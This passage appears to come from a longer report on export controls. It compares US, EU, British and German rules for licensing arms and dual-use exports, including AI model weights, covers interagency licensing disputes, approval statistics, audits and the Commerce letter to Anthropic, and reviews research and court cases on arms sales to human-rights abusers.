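The United States accounted for 40% of global arms transfers between 2018 and 2022, according to *President Biden Issues Conventional Arms Transfer Policy That Emphasizes Human Rights Considerations*, a law journal note. Each president can issue a conventional arms transfer policy, which sets out the considerations that should guide officials on these sales. The policy is not binding in itself, according to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Arms Policy Boosts Human Rights Focus*. Sales must also comply with statutes such as the Arms Export Control Act.

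*New Policies Promote Arms, Drone Exports* (Abramson, 2018) describes the U.S. arms transfer policies of 1995 and 2014 as including a list of criteria that officials had to consider, with no instructions on how much each should count. The Trump administration's policy of April 2018 explicitly added economic security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum Regarding U.S. Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* placed it alongside national security and foreign policy as an objective of arms transfers, and noted that the defense industry employed more than 1.7 million people.

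The Biden administration revoked that policy in February 2023, according to *Unpacking Biden's Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (Chappell and Tolany, 2023). The White House's *National Security Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (2023) began by describing arms transfers as a tool of foreign policy. It also barred officials from authorizing a transfer if they judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for certain human rights abuses, as *Biden Administration Issues Revised Conventional Arms Transfer Policy* (McBrien, 2023) reports.

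Under the American rule, officials still weighed benefits against harms, but no benefit could justify a transfer if the chance of such abuses was above 50%. A sale with a 30% chance of abuse would have been under the limit, so officials could have counted jobs and alliances in its favor. Switzerland interprets the Arms Trade Treaty as setting the same limit.

The limit lasted about two years. In April 2025, President Trump reinstated the 2018 policy through Executive Order 14268, according to the Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*. The 2018 policy has a much narrower limit, which bars a transfer if officials actually know that the recipient will use the arms for genocide, war crimes or similar atrocities. A strong suspicion of abuse therefore counts against a sale but does not bar it.

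The White House's *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), a further order issued in February 2026, made industrial aims more prominent. It instructs officials to use foreign purchases and capital to expand American weapons production, and to give priority to buyers that have invested in their own defense, matter to American military plans, or "contribute to our economic security." It also calls for a catalog of weapons that the government will encourage allies to buy.

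The Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, argues that the order "effectively flips the hierarchy of objectives" by putting commerce above foreign policy. It accepts that every arms transfer policy since 1995 has considered the defense industry, but says no earlier one put industry at the center. IGCC (2026), a University of California research institute, is more sympathetic. It links the order to concern about whether American factories can make enough weapons, and describes rebuilding that capacity as a bipartisan priority.

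Most of the order's objectives concern production, which supports Stimson's point about emphasis. But the order supplements the 2018 policy and does not tell officials to accept a risk of war crimes in return for industrial benefits. In terms of the inequality, it gives V more weight without changing what counts towards H. It can also give officials an industrial reason to refuse or delay a sale, because it tells them to avoid lengthening backlogs for equipment that American or allied forces need.

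Stimson also asks how officials will decide when economic and foreign policy aims conflict, which the order does not specify. Any rule that requires weighing such aims has this problem, because there is no agreed dollar value for a death or a lost ally. A contract has a value in dollars, whereas the harm is uncertain, may come years later, and often falls on foreigners who can't vote in the exporting country's elections. Officials will probably give too much weight to the commercial side because it is far easier to measure.

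The commercial benefit of an export and its security risk tend to grow together. A larger arms order earns the seller more money and gives the buyer more weapons. Similarly, a foreign military might pay most for the AI model that most improves its operations.

Weighing has an advantage over a strict limit when refusing a license would also cause harm. A country facing invasion, for example, may have a poor human rights record but urgently need air defenses. A strict limit could leave its people unprotected, and officials may reasonably want to take that into account. This is a reason to count the export's security benefit, but not the seller's profit.

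### Counting the cost when the list is written

For dual-use items, including AI, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the main economic test earlier. Under the policy statement in section 4811, the government should use export controls only after fully considering their impact on the American economy, and only as far as its security and foreign policy aims require. The section also treats leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing as a national security need. It links that leadership to American companies' ability to compete abroad, so officials must keep checking how controls affect both.

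This law is less exact than the listing inequality, P > C. "Full consideration" requires officials to examine the economic cost but sets no limit on it. The Commerce Department could conclude that a control would cost an industry billions and still impose it.

Section 4817 is more specific about emerging technologies. Before controlling one, officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how effectively the control would limit its spread. They must also allow a period for public comment.

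If Commerce were considering a new entry to cover Cedar, the powerful closed model in the earlier example, it would have to ask whether foreign laboratories had anything similar, since foreign availability reduces the harm that a control can prevent. It would also have to ask whether lost foreign sales would leave Cedar's developer with less money for research. If thieves or foreign competitors were likely to obtain the same capability within months, the control would have little benefit, and the cost to the developer might exceed it.

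Once an item is listed, economic effects count again in individual license decisions, this time as a reason to refuse. Section 4815 of the act requires officials to assess how a proposed export would affect the US defense industrial base, meaning the companies and workers that supply the military, and to deny the license if the effect would be significantly negative. The applicant must disclose whether the export would allow significant foreign production of items relevant to that industry.

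The act counts an export as damaging if it would reduce the supply of something the Defense Department is likely to buy, cut American production of an item that came from federally funded research, or eliminate jobs whose skills military production needs. Suppose the only American maker of a laser crystal that the military buys wants to sell its production process to a company in a friendly country. Officials should refuse if the sale would cause the American plant to close, even if the buyer is trustworthy and the price is excellent. The manufacturer's commercial interest conflicts with the country's industrial interest here, so "economic effects" can't simply count as a benefit of exporting.

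In principle, a listing test removes lobbying over individual contracts. The American test only partly does so, because the act has nothing like Article 10 to stop commercial interests from affecting later decisions. The government can also relax the license policy for an item already on the list, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip.

Officials also have to describe a danger on the list before anyone applies for a license. This is difficult with AI because developers and users often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained. The count of training operations in entry 4E091 was only a rough substitute for knowing a model's capabilities. If officials leave a class of models off the list because controlling all of them would cost too much, even a particularly dangerous model in that class is uncontrolled unless an end-use rule applies.

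Commerce can use an interim control under section 4817, such as the one in its letter to Anthropic, to respond to a capability nobody foresaw. But the control takes effect without prior public comment, so competitors, customers and outside experts cannot first question the government's view of the danger or the economic cost.

### Which rule a model license would fall under

Because the American list has no entry for model weights, the rule now depends on what triggers the license requirement rather than on the listing test. If the trigger were an end-use control on a foreign military-intelligence user, BIS would presume that the license should be denied. This resembles a risk limit, although the applicant could try to overcome that presumption.

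If an is-informed letter created the license requirement, officials would probably weigh the security risk against the commercial and diplomatic harm from refusing a license, though the act has no formula for doing so. The act's defense-industry test would still apply, but it can only count against a license. The president's arms transfer policy would normally be irrelevant because it covers weapons and certain items on the Commerce Control List.

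A European export license for an AI model would not automatically fall under the Common Position either. Article 6 extends the eight criteria to dual-use items for foreign armies and internal security forces, but only if the items are on the EU's dual-use list, which does not include model weights. A French developer could therefore sell weights to a foreign army without triggering Article 10. If one of the EU's catch-all controls required a license, officials would have to take the Common Position's considerations into account along with others under the dual-use regulation, which is closer to weighing them than to applying a fixed limit like Article 10's.

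Britain would apply its risk limit more directly, because its criteria cover every licensing decision on strategically controlled goods, software and technology. They would apply only if the developer needed a license. Under changes that Trevelyan announced in 2021, the government can require a license for unlisted items going to the military, police or security forces of an embargoed destination, including China, by informing the exporter. If a British company received such a notice about selling a model to a Chinese police force, officials would assess the sale under criterion two. They would have to refuse the license if they found a clear risk that the police might use the model for repression, however much the police were willing to pay.

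## Who decides a license and how disagreements are settled

Export laws leave officials room to decide how much risk is too much, so the outcome can depend on which officials decide. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for dual-use items, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can each review any application. According to BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State shares those concerns and also covers sanctions, terrorism and crime control. A department may tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain kinds of application.

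Suppose Defense wants to refuse the gravity meter sale because it suspects the survey company of passing measurements to a foreign navy, while Commerce, State and Energy would approve it. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981, Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995) sets the procedure for settling the dispute, and BIS's regulations largely repeat it.

### From the Operating Committee to the President

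| Stage | Who decides | How | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | Approves, announces a refusal, returns or refers the application | 9 days |
| Agency review | Defense, State and Energy | Each makes a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | Chair decides alone in most cases | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
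| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | Personal decision | No deadline in the order |

The time limits add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit.

At the Operating Committee, Defense would have to persuade only the chair, who hears the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, compares the role to a judge's. Kim says the chair applies the existing rules to the facts, and an agency that dislikes the result should try to get the rules changed.

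If Defense lost, a Senate-confirmed official would have to sign its appeal to the advisory committee and cite the legal basis. Each of the four departments has one vote on that committee, and a tie leaves the chair's earlier decision in place, so Defense would need both State and Energy on its side to stop the sale. If it lost again, only the secretary of defense could appeal further, in writing, and few secretaries would do so over an item as minor as a gravity meter.

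Most disputes end early. Kim wrote in 2021 that about 1% of applications had traditionally reached the Operating Committee and that agencies appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions. At the 2025 volume of applications, those rates would mean about 300 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals a year. The actual numbers may be higher, because new restrictions on Huawei and Chinese military users had already added many cases by the time she left.

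The Operating Committee decides a few kinds of cases by majority vote, including those on commercial communications satellites and certain jet engine technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 added emerging technologies to these. Commerce cited the act's emerging-technology provision in its letter to Anthropic, so if agencies disagreed over a license for a model controlled under that provision, the chair might not be able to decide alone.

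Commercial interests are a formal consideration at the highest level of this system. The executive order requires the cabinet-level board to consider the domestic economy along with national security, foreign policy and weapons proliferation, but the order does not rank these factors.

A president could also change the procedure fairly easily. A new order could change the votes, although BIS would have to amend its regulations. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* (2018) contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order, though *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 2018 act as having codified it. The 1995 order gives companies no right to sue if officials break its terms.

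### Approval rates and waiting times

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023 and approved 85% of them, taking 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* puts the average at 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. The report gives no approval or refusal rate alongside those figures.

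An approval rate is hard to interpret because officials return many applications without a decision, often for missing information. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that including or excluding these applications changes the approval rate. For example, the State Department approved about 82% of nearly 3,000 applications for arms exports to South Korea over three years, returned almost all the others, and denied three, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The approval rate rises to 99.9% if only approvals and denials are counted.

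In defense of its 62-day average, BIS notes that it is well under the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews. But the average covers only applications that BIS finished processing, so a case still waiting at the end of the year does not raise it. In the CSIS survey, 56% of exporters reported average waits of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses and overrepresented semiconductor exports, so it is weak evidence about the typical applicant. It does suggest that some companies wait far longer than the official average.

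A letter to BIS published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. Leaving an application unanswered stops a sale just as a refusal would. It also bypasses the dispute procedure, because the company receives no reasons to rebut and the other agencies have no decision to appeal.

### Whether Commerce favors the exporter

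Critics object that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) belongs to a department that promotes American trade. The bureau's *FY 2023 Annual Report* describes the BIS mission as combining effective controls with promoting American technology leadership. The 2025 report lists AI partnership deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the bureau's achievements, along with tariffs that it credits with attracting hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

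Commerce's record on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that the government considers a security or foreign policy risk, gives the criticism some support. From 2018 to 2023, BIS approved about two-thirds of applications involving Chinese parties on the list (2,641 of 3,934), according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). But Defense, State and Energy could review the same applications, so these figures don't show that Commerce overruled anyone. They also don't show how sensitive the items were. The restrictions on Huawei, for example, covered low-level technology that the company could previously buy without a license.

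Kim replies that Commerce votes to refuse a license, whatever the economic cost, when an export would clearly harm American forces or help spread weapons of mass destruction. In less obvious cases, she says, its officials may know that the buyer can get a substitute elsewhere, so a refusal would hurt only the American seller. She adds that the chair went against Defense's advice when the facts or the regulations did not support a refusal. Kim was defending a committee she had run, and she had joined a law firm by the time she wrote. The committee's deliberations are closed, so outsiders can't check her account.

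A more general argument against giving the decision to a security ministry is that defense officials have reason to refuse too often. They will take the blame if a licensed sensor turns up in an enemy missile, but nobody is likely to blame them for a lost contract. Commerce has reason to approve too often, because disappointed exporters complain at once, while the harm from a bad license may take years to appear. Having both departments review the application helps correct for this, but in a close case the tie rule favors the decision of the chair, who is employed by Commerce.

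In 2021 the House considered an amendment that, according to Kim, would have let any single agency's view prevail, but it failed. Such a rule would let one agency stop a dangerous license when no other agency saw the danger, but it would also let that agency block a harmless sale over everyone else's objections.

Recent decisions suggest that the administration in office can matter more than which department runs the licensing process. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List over four years, while BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. The same department ran the process in both periods, but the rate fell from nearly 400 licenses every nine months to 16. BIS does not say how many companies applied in each period.

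Responsibility for licensing many firearms moved in the other direction, from State to Commerce, in March 2020. Commerce restricted sales to 36 countries under Biden. It repealed the restriction under Trump in 2025, arguing that the restriction had let foreign manufacturers take the market without making Americans safer.

### Arms sales, Britain and Germany

The State Department decides whether to license commercial exports of items on the US Munitions List, under authority the president has delegated to it, as Visual Compliance's *Executive Order 13637* explains. The decision is therefore made by diplomats, who have their own reasons to please a buyer, especially an ally. Congress has a larger role than it does for dual-use goods. The administration must notify Congress of major arms sales in advance, and Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, although the president can veto the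 resolution.

For dual-use goods, Congress gets advance notice mostly in narrow categories. Congressional committees get 30 days' notice of certain sensitive exports to countries the United States designates as supporters of terrorism, which BIS's regulations list as Iran, North Korea and Syria. Since August 2025, BIS must also report each year on license applications involving the Entity List, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Congress can use the annual report to criticize a decision, but it receives the report too late to stop the shipment.

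Britain's Department for Business and Trade houses the unit that licenses exports, including weapons. The unit made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licenses in 2025, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. Global Sanctions' *UK publishes strategic export control licensing statistics for Q2 2025* (2025) reports that the unit approved 96% of applications in the first half of that year. Germany's licensing office, BAFA, similarly comes under the economics ministry, but ministers decide the most politically sensitive arms sales.

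The high British approval rate doesn't prove that a trade department is lenient. Exporters have little reason to apply for a license they expect the government to refuse, and many applications are for ordinary sales to friendly countries.

### What auditors found

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports that nearly a fifth of the licensing staff have left, so the shortage has probably worsened.

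GAO also found that reviewing agencies could not easily see everything BIS knew about an application. BIS kept its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified site that few Defense and Energy staff could use. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing a license just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS shared more information during it. Some cases may therefore reach the Operating Committee more because reviewers lacked documents than because agencies disagreed about risk.

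The committee's decision was not always final. Defense said BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the committee had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the sale. Defense officials learned of the changes only when they looked up old licenses as precedents. Even if BIS was right about all five, it had acted without consulting the agencies that had asked for the conditions. Commerce accepted GAO's four recommendations, including one to consult those agencies before removing conditions.

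A more favorable audit, by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024), judged the approval process adequate to reduce the risk of wrongly approving exports to China that might help its military. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approvals and found none that broke the regulations. If the sample was random, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 4%, or some 700 licenses. The audit also tested only whether officials followed the rules, so it doesn't show whether the rules themselves allowed too much.

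Officials rarely inspect a buyer before they decide. BIS completed 54 pre-license checks in fiscal 2025, roughly one for every 560 applications it processed that calendar year. It made 1,786 checks after shipment, but these can only catch a diversion that has already happened, and for model weights even a perfect check would come too late to prevent copying. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a June 2026 audit found BIS was not effectively monitoring some of the post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong.

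### How an is-informed letter changes the balance

The interagency procedure applies to license applications, but BIS can create a new license requirement on its own by sending an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had received no interagency review and had not needed any.

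The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to follow a stricter procedure to put a foreign company on the Entity List. Under its published rules, an interagency committee votes, and an agency that loses can appeal through the same higher bodies that settle license disputes, up to the President. The Defense Department could therefore contest the listing of one Chinese chip company, but it had no formal vote on a letter that stopped foreign access to two American models worldwide.

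Such a letter also stops a transfer immediately, and the company has to persuade the government to allow it. In a license review, the burden is on the agency that wants to stop the sale, which has 30 days to make its case. The other departments regain their formal role if the company applies for a license. But S&P Global reports that Commerce partially reversed its restriction on Anthropic after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, less than the 39 days allowed for the first two stages of an ordinary review.

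Kessler also testified that BIS does not assess how dangerous a model is. CAISI, the testing center in Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does that work. Kessler said the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models. CAISI may be independent of the developers, but it answers to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who sent the letter. No other department had to agree with its findings.

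Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. Jayapal called the episode a sign of ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but doubted the government could make the next developer come forward.

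The Republican objections reported by S&P Global were more about BIS's priorities than the letter. Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Bill Huizenga asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 request from four committee chairmen to address risks in sectors such as chip-making equipment and undersea cables.

Kessler told Self that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He still expected further rules on frontier models, and he pointed to a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access before release. He told Bera that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not volunteer access. This explains why a developer might cooperate, but it does not answer Meeks's objection, because a company cannot look up in advance what would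 cause BIS to send it a letter.

The Anthropic case also weakens the claim that Commerce goes easy on exporters, because Commerce acted alone in restricting two of the country's most advanced commercial products. A department that can act without the others may be too strict in one case and too lenient in another, with nobody able to correct either mistake.

### A chip rule written by other departments

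Commerce can also lose control of the policy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Treasury has no vote at any stage of the licensing procedure, and the National Security Council is part of the White House.

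WilmerHale sees the announcement's wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. That is plausible, because agencies do not usually announce that someone else wrote their regulations, and BIS may have wanted to distance itself from this one. The announcement leaves out what the departments disagreed about, so readers can't tell from it whether commercial concerns lost. But it shows that officials outside the licensing committees can decide which exports those committees review.

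BIS still handles the resulting license applications. The rule also gives the agency a new power to tell individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to particular people or places.

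## What arms-export decisions show about the rules in practice

If the criteria for arms exports work as written, governments that torture and kill their citizens should receive fewer weapons than comparable governments with better records. Most political scientists who have looked for this difference in decades of delivery data have not found it. British judges have examined the same problem in cases where ministers had to give reasons for particular sales.

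### Deliveries from four Western suppliers

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, examined the major weapons that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States delivered to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. They used the database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which covers aircraft, ships, armored vehicles, missiles and other major weapons but not rifles. They scored each developing country's human rights record from 1, where the rule of law prevails, to 5, where torture and political murder are widespread.

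One calculation estimated the odds that a country received any weapons from a given supplier in a given year. Another estimated each recipient's share of the supplier's total. Both controlled for the country's income, military capacity and armed conflicts, its distance from the supplier, and any alliance or trade between them.

A worse human rights record made no statistically significant difference to whether a country received weapons from the United States, France, Britain or Germany. Among recipients of American weapons, the coefficients imply that each step down the five-point human rights scale went with a share about 28% larger, though this result was significant only at the loosest conventional level. France and Britain gave larger shares to less democratic buyers. A country ten points lower on a 21-point democracy scale received roughly 90% more from France and 55% more from Britain.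 Germany gave such a country about 43% less, but this difference disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer compared only the most autocratic countries with all the others.

Commercial and military ties predicted arms deliveries better. The odds of receiving American weapons were about 3.4 times as high for US allies as for other countries, and important trading partners were more likely to receive weapons from the United States, Britain and France.

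These results suggest that governments sold mainly to friends and customers, but they don't show that the criteria had no effect. The British estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 40% cut in the odds of a delivery to a 37% increase for each step down the human rights scale. A rule that stopped a fair number of British sales could easily go unnoticed in data of this size.

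An earlier, more encouraging study of the United States, published by the political scientist Shannon Blanton in 2005, found that abusive governments were less likely to qualify for American arms, although those that qualified did not receive less. Blanton counted sales agreements, including those for small arms. Perkins and Neumayer suggest that the United States may have been stricter about small arms, or that her result came from leaving out alliances, trade and military capacity.

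The type of weapon seems to matter. In *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, Johnson and Willardson studied the same four suppliers from 1976 to 2009 and separated deliveries by weapon type. They reasoned that a government worried about repression might refuse to sell armored vehicles but still sell weapons of little use against a crowd. Of the four suppliers, only the United States was less likely to send land weapons to countries with worse human rights records.

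Germany has a reputation for restraint, which makes it a useful test. Platte-Burghardt and Leuffen (2016), in *German Arms Exports*, analyzed Germany's exports of major weapons from 1992 to 2013 with a similar two-stage method. They found no support for the claim that human rights in the buyer's country played an important role. Johnson and Willardson summarize the study as showing that abuses made German deliveries more likely and larger, which is a stronger claim than the one in its abstract.

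### Before and after the European rules

EU governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct on arms exports in 1998 and turned it into the binding Common Position in 2008. In Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023), the arms-control researcher Chiara Bonaiuti compared the share of each country's major weapons exports that went to "not free" states in the decade before these rules took hold and the decade after. She used the classifications of Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights.

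| Exporter | Share to "not free" states, 1990–2000 | Share, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26.9% | 57.3% |
| France | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Italy | 3.1% | 36.4% |
| Sweden | 4.0% | 34.5% |
| Germany | 2.6% | 26.2% |

Bonaiuti points out that Italy, Sweden and Germany have stricter national laws and send a smaller share of their arms exports to "not free" states, which might mean that strict laws work. The trend supports this less well, because that share grew about as much in the strict countries (by 33 percentage points in Italy, 31 in Sweden and 24 in Germany) as in the permissive ones (30 in the UK and 21 in France). Voters who dislike arms sales might also produce both strict laws and cautious ministers, in which case the laws would explain less of the difference.

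The increase doesn't prove that the European rules failed, either. Freedom House has classed more countries as "not free" since 2006, and rich autocracies bought more weapons. The share of world arms exports going to such states also rose, and it stayed above the EU's share from 2004 to 2021. Bonaiuti attributes the gap to European attention to human rights. But the gap already existed in 2004, so the Common Position can't have created it, though the 1998 code might have.

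Jennifer Erickson, a political scientist at Boston College, followed nine leading EU exporters year by year from 1990 to 2010. For a short time in the early 2000s, soon after the code was adopted, countries with the best human rights records received European small arms more often than those with the worst. The pattern then reversed, so any improvement the code caused did not last, although most of the yearly differences were not statistically significant. In major weapons, countries with "bad" records consistently received more than the best performers, while those with "very bad" records did not differ significantly from the best.

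Democracies look slightly better when compared with other suppliers. SIPRI found that the mix of free, partly free and not free states among buyers from the eight largest democratic exporters was almost the same as among all the world's countries. Russia and China sold disproportionately to less free states. By this count, democracies neither favored nor avoided repressive buyers.

### What the figures leave out

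Official refusal rates leave out the sales that companies never applied for because they expected a refusal. German companies can also ask the government informally whether it would approve a sale before they sign a contract. A strict rule that everyone understands could therefore produce almost no refusals.

German figures show how hard licensing statistics can be to interpret. IFAIR's *German Arms Transfer to North Africa and the Middle East* counts 4,351 licenses, worth €4.5 billion, that Germany granted between 1999 and 2013 for exports to states in the region with internal armed conflicts. Germany refused 171 applications, worth €76 million. It therefore approved about 96% of applications, and the average refused sale was worth about €440,000, compared with about €1 million for an approved one. Officials may have been more lenient with large contracts, or companies may have consulted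 ministers about large contracts beforehand and not applied for those likely to be refused.

Delivery data avoid part of this problem, because a sale that nobody applied for still lowers the total delivered. But they don't measure how much a buyer wanted. Suppose a repressive government would buy ten armored vehicles a year without any rules, and a democracy of the same size would buy four. If export criteria block four of the ten sales, the repressive government still gets six. The data would show it receiving more weapons than the democracy, even though the criteria had cut its purchases by 40%. Perkins and Neumayer tried to allow for demand by including conflict, income and military capacity, but these are rough substitutes for knowing what each government had asked to buy.

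The criteria also apply to a particular item and its likely use, whereas the studies score the whole recipient country. If a supplier sells a minesweeper to a government that tortures prisoners, the studies count the sale against the supplier, even though it might meet every criterion.

Studies of individual decisions give more direct evidence of officials' motives. *Normative power and organized hypocrisy* traces EU arms exports to Libya between 2005 and 2010, before the country's civil war. It concludes that governments knew the risks but, in a competitive market, chose commercial advantage over restraint.

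### Saudi Arabia in the British courts

Courts can require officials to give reasons that don't appear in the statistics, but they have been reluctant to overrule those reasons. *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008) concerned a criminal inquiry, not a license. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major corruption, began investigating whether the British manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes to win arms contracts in Saudi Arabia. In 2006, as investigators prepared to examine Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to end cooperation against terrorism and abandon a planned purchase of Typhoon fighters. The office's director dropped the inquiry that December. Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), took him to court.

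They relied partly on Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention, which forbids letting national economic interest or relations with another state influence a bribery case. Like Article 10 of the Common Position, it is meant to exclude certain reasons from a decision. The director replied that he had acted to protect British lives from terrorism and had given no weight to the contract.

The High Court ruled in April 2008 that the director had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. In July the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling and held that he was entitled to put the danger to British lives first. Parliament had not made Article 5 part of domestic law. The law lords saw no need to settle what it required, because the director would have made the same decision anyway.

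By then Saudi Arabia had ordered 72 Typhoons for a reported £4.4 billion. The order shows why a ban on commercial reasons is hard to enforce, though it doesn't prove that money influenced the director. The Saudis had threatened to cancel the contract and withhold intelligence, so stopping the inquiry to protect one also protected the other.

CAAT went to court again over the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition had been bombing since March 2015, partly with British-made aircraft and bombs. The dispute was over criterion two, which bars sales that carry a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. The litigation revealed that in early 2016 the head of the licensing unit had advised suspending sales, but ministers had continued them. Ministers had an alliance and one of BAE's most important customers to protect, but they defended the sales purely as a judgment about risk.

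In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled against the government on one point. Officials had studied Saudi training, assurances and targeting procedures without trying to decide whether past air strikes had broken the law. The court held that they could not rationally assess future risk without attempting that question, even if they could not answer it for every strike. It ordered ministers to take the decisions again, but it did not cancel any licenses or find that the risk was clear. Meanwhile, the government promised to grant no new licenses for equipment that the coalition might use in Yemen, though companies could keep shipping under existing licenses.

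Ministers announced the new decision in July 2020. They accepted that some strikes might have been violations, but described these as isolated incidents without a pattern and resumed licensing. CAAT challenged this decision too, and the High Court rejected the challenge in June 2023 after hearing some of the evidence in secret. The judges had to decide only whether a reasonable minister could have reached the same conclusion. CAAT's 2019 victory delayed new licenses for about a year and made officials examine past strikes, but the sales went ahead.

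### F-35 parts for Israel

In the Yemen cases, ministers denied that the risk was clear, but in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) they accepted that it was and still allowed the exports. The government had concluded by September 2024 that there was a clear risk Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of the laws of war in Gaza. It suspended about 30 of some 350 licenses, including those for F-35 fighter parts going directly to Israel, but exempted parts going into the aircraft's shared international supply.

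British companies make about 15% of each F-35. Their parts go into a common pool for all the countries that fly it, and ministers said they could not keep the parts from Israel without disrupting the supply to everyone else. The defense secretary advised that the disruption would weaken NATO and damage American confidence in Britain. The government did not openly cite revenue as a reason. It put an alliance and a shared supply program ahead of a criterion that, as written, required refusal.

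It could do so because the British criteria are policy rather than statute, and ministers may depart from policy for good reason. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, argued that the exception was unlawful and breached Britain's treaty obligations. In June 2025 the High Court dismissed the claim. It held that ministers answerable to Parliament, not judges, should decide whether Britain must withdraw from a defense program they consider vital. It also declined to rule on treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law.

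Dutch judges were more willing to intervene over the same aircraft. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel because of a clear risk of serious violations. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the minister, not the judges, should reassess the license, but it kept the ban in place while he did so. Practical differences may explain part of the contrast. The Dutch parts left a warehouse in the Netherlands for a known destination, so the government could stop shipments to Israel alone.

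### Germany's halt on sales to Saudi Arabia

Germany gave up valuable arms sales to Saudi Arabia, but its written promises alone had not stopped them. In March 2018 the governing parties agreed to end arms exports to countries directly involved in the Yemen war, with room for exceptions. The government approved about €416 million of exports to Saudi Arabia that year. Chancellor Angela Merkel halted new approvals only after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October. In November the government also stopped deliveries it had already approved.

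The Peene shipyard on the Baltic coast, which was building more than 30 patrol boats for Saudi Arabia, had to put workers on short hours. Egypt later took some of the boats, which reduced the loss. The direct cost to Germany as a whole was small, since €416 million was about 0.03% of its goods exports in 2018.

The halt was more expensive for Germany's partners, whose weapons contained German parts. BAE was negotiating to sell Saudi Arabia another 48 Typhoons, worth billions of pounds, and needed German approval to deliver them. Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, wrote to his German counterpart in early 2019 to press for an exemption. The French ambassador in Berlin warned that European companies would start designing weapons without German parts. The dispute was also partly about security. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, notes that EU governments disagreed over whether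 arming Saudi Arabia would help stabilize the Gulf.

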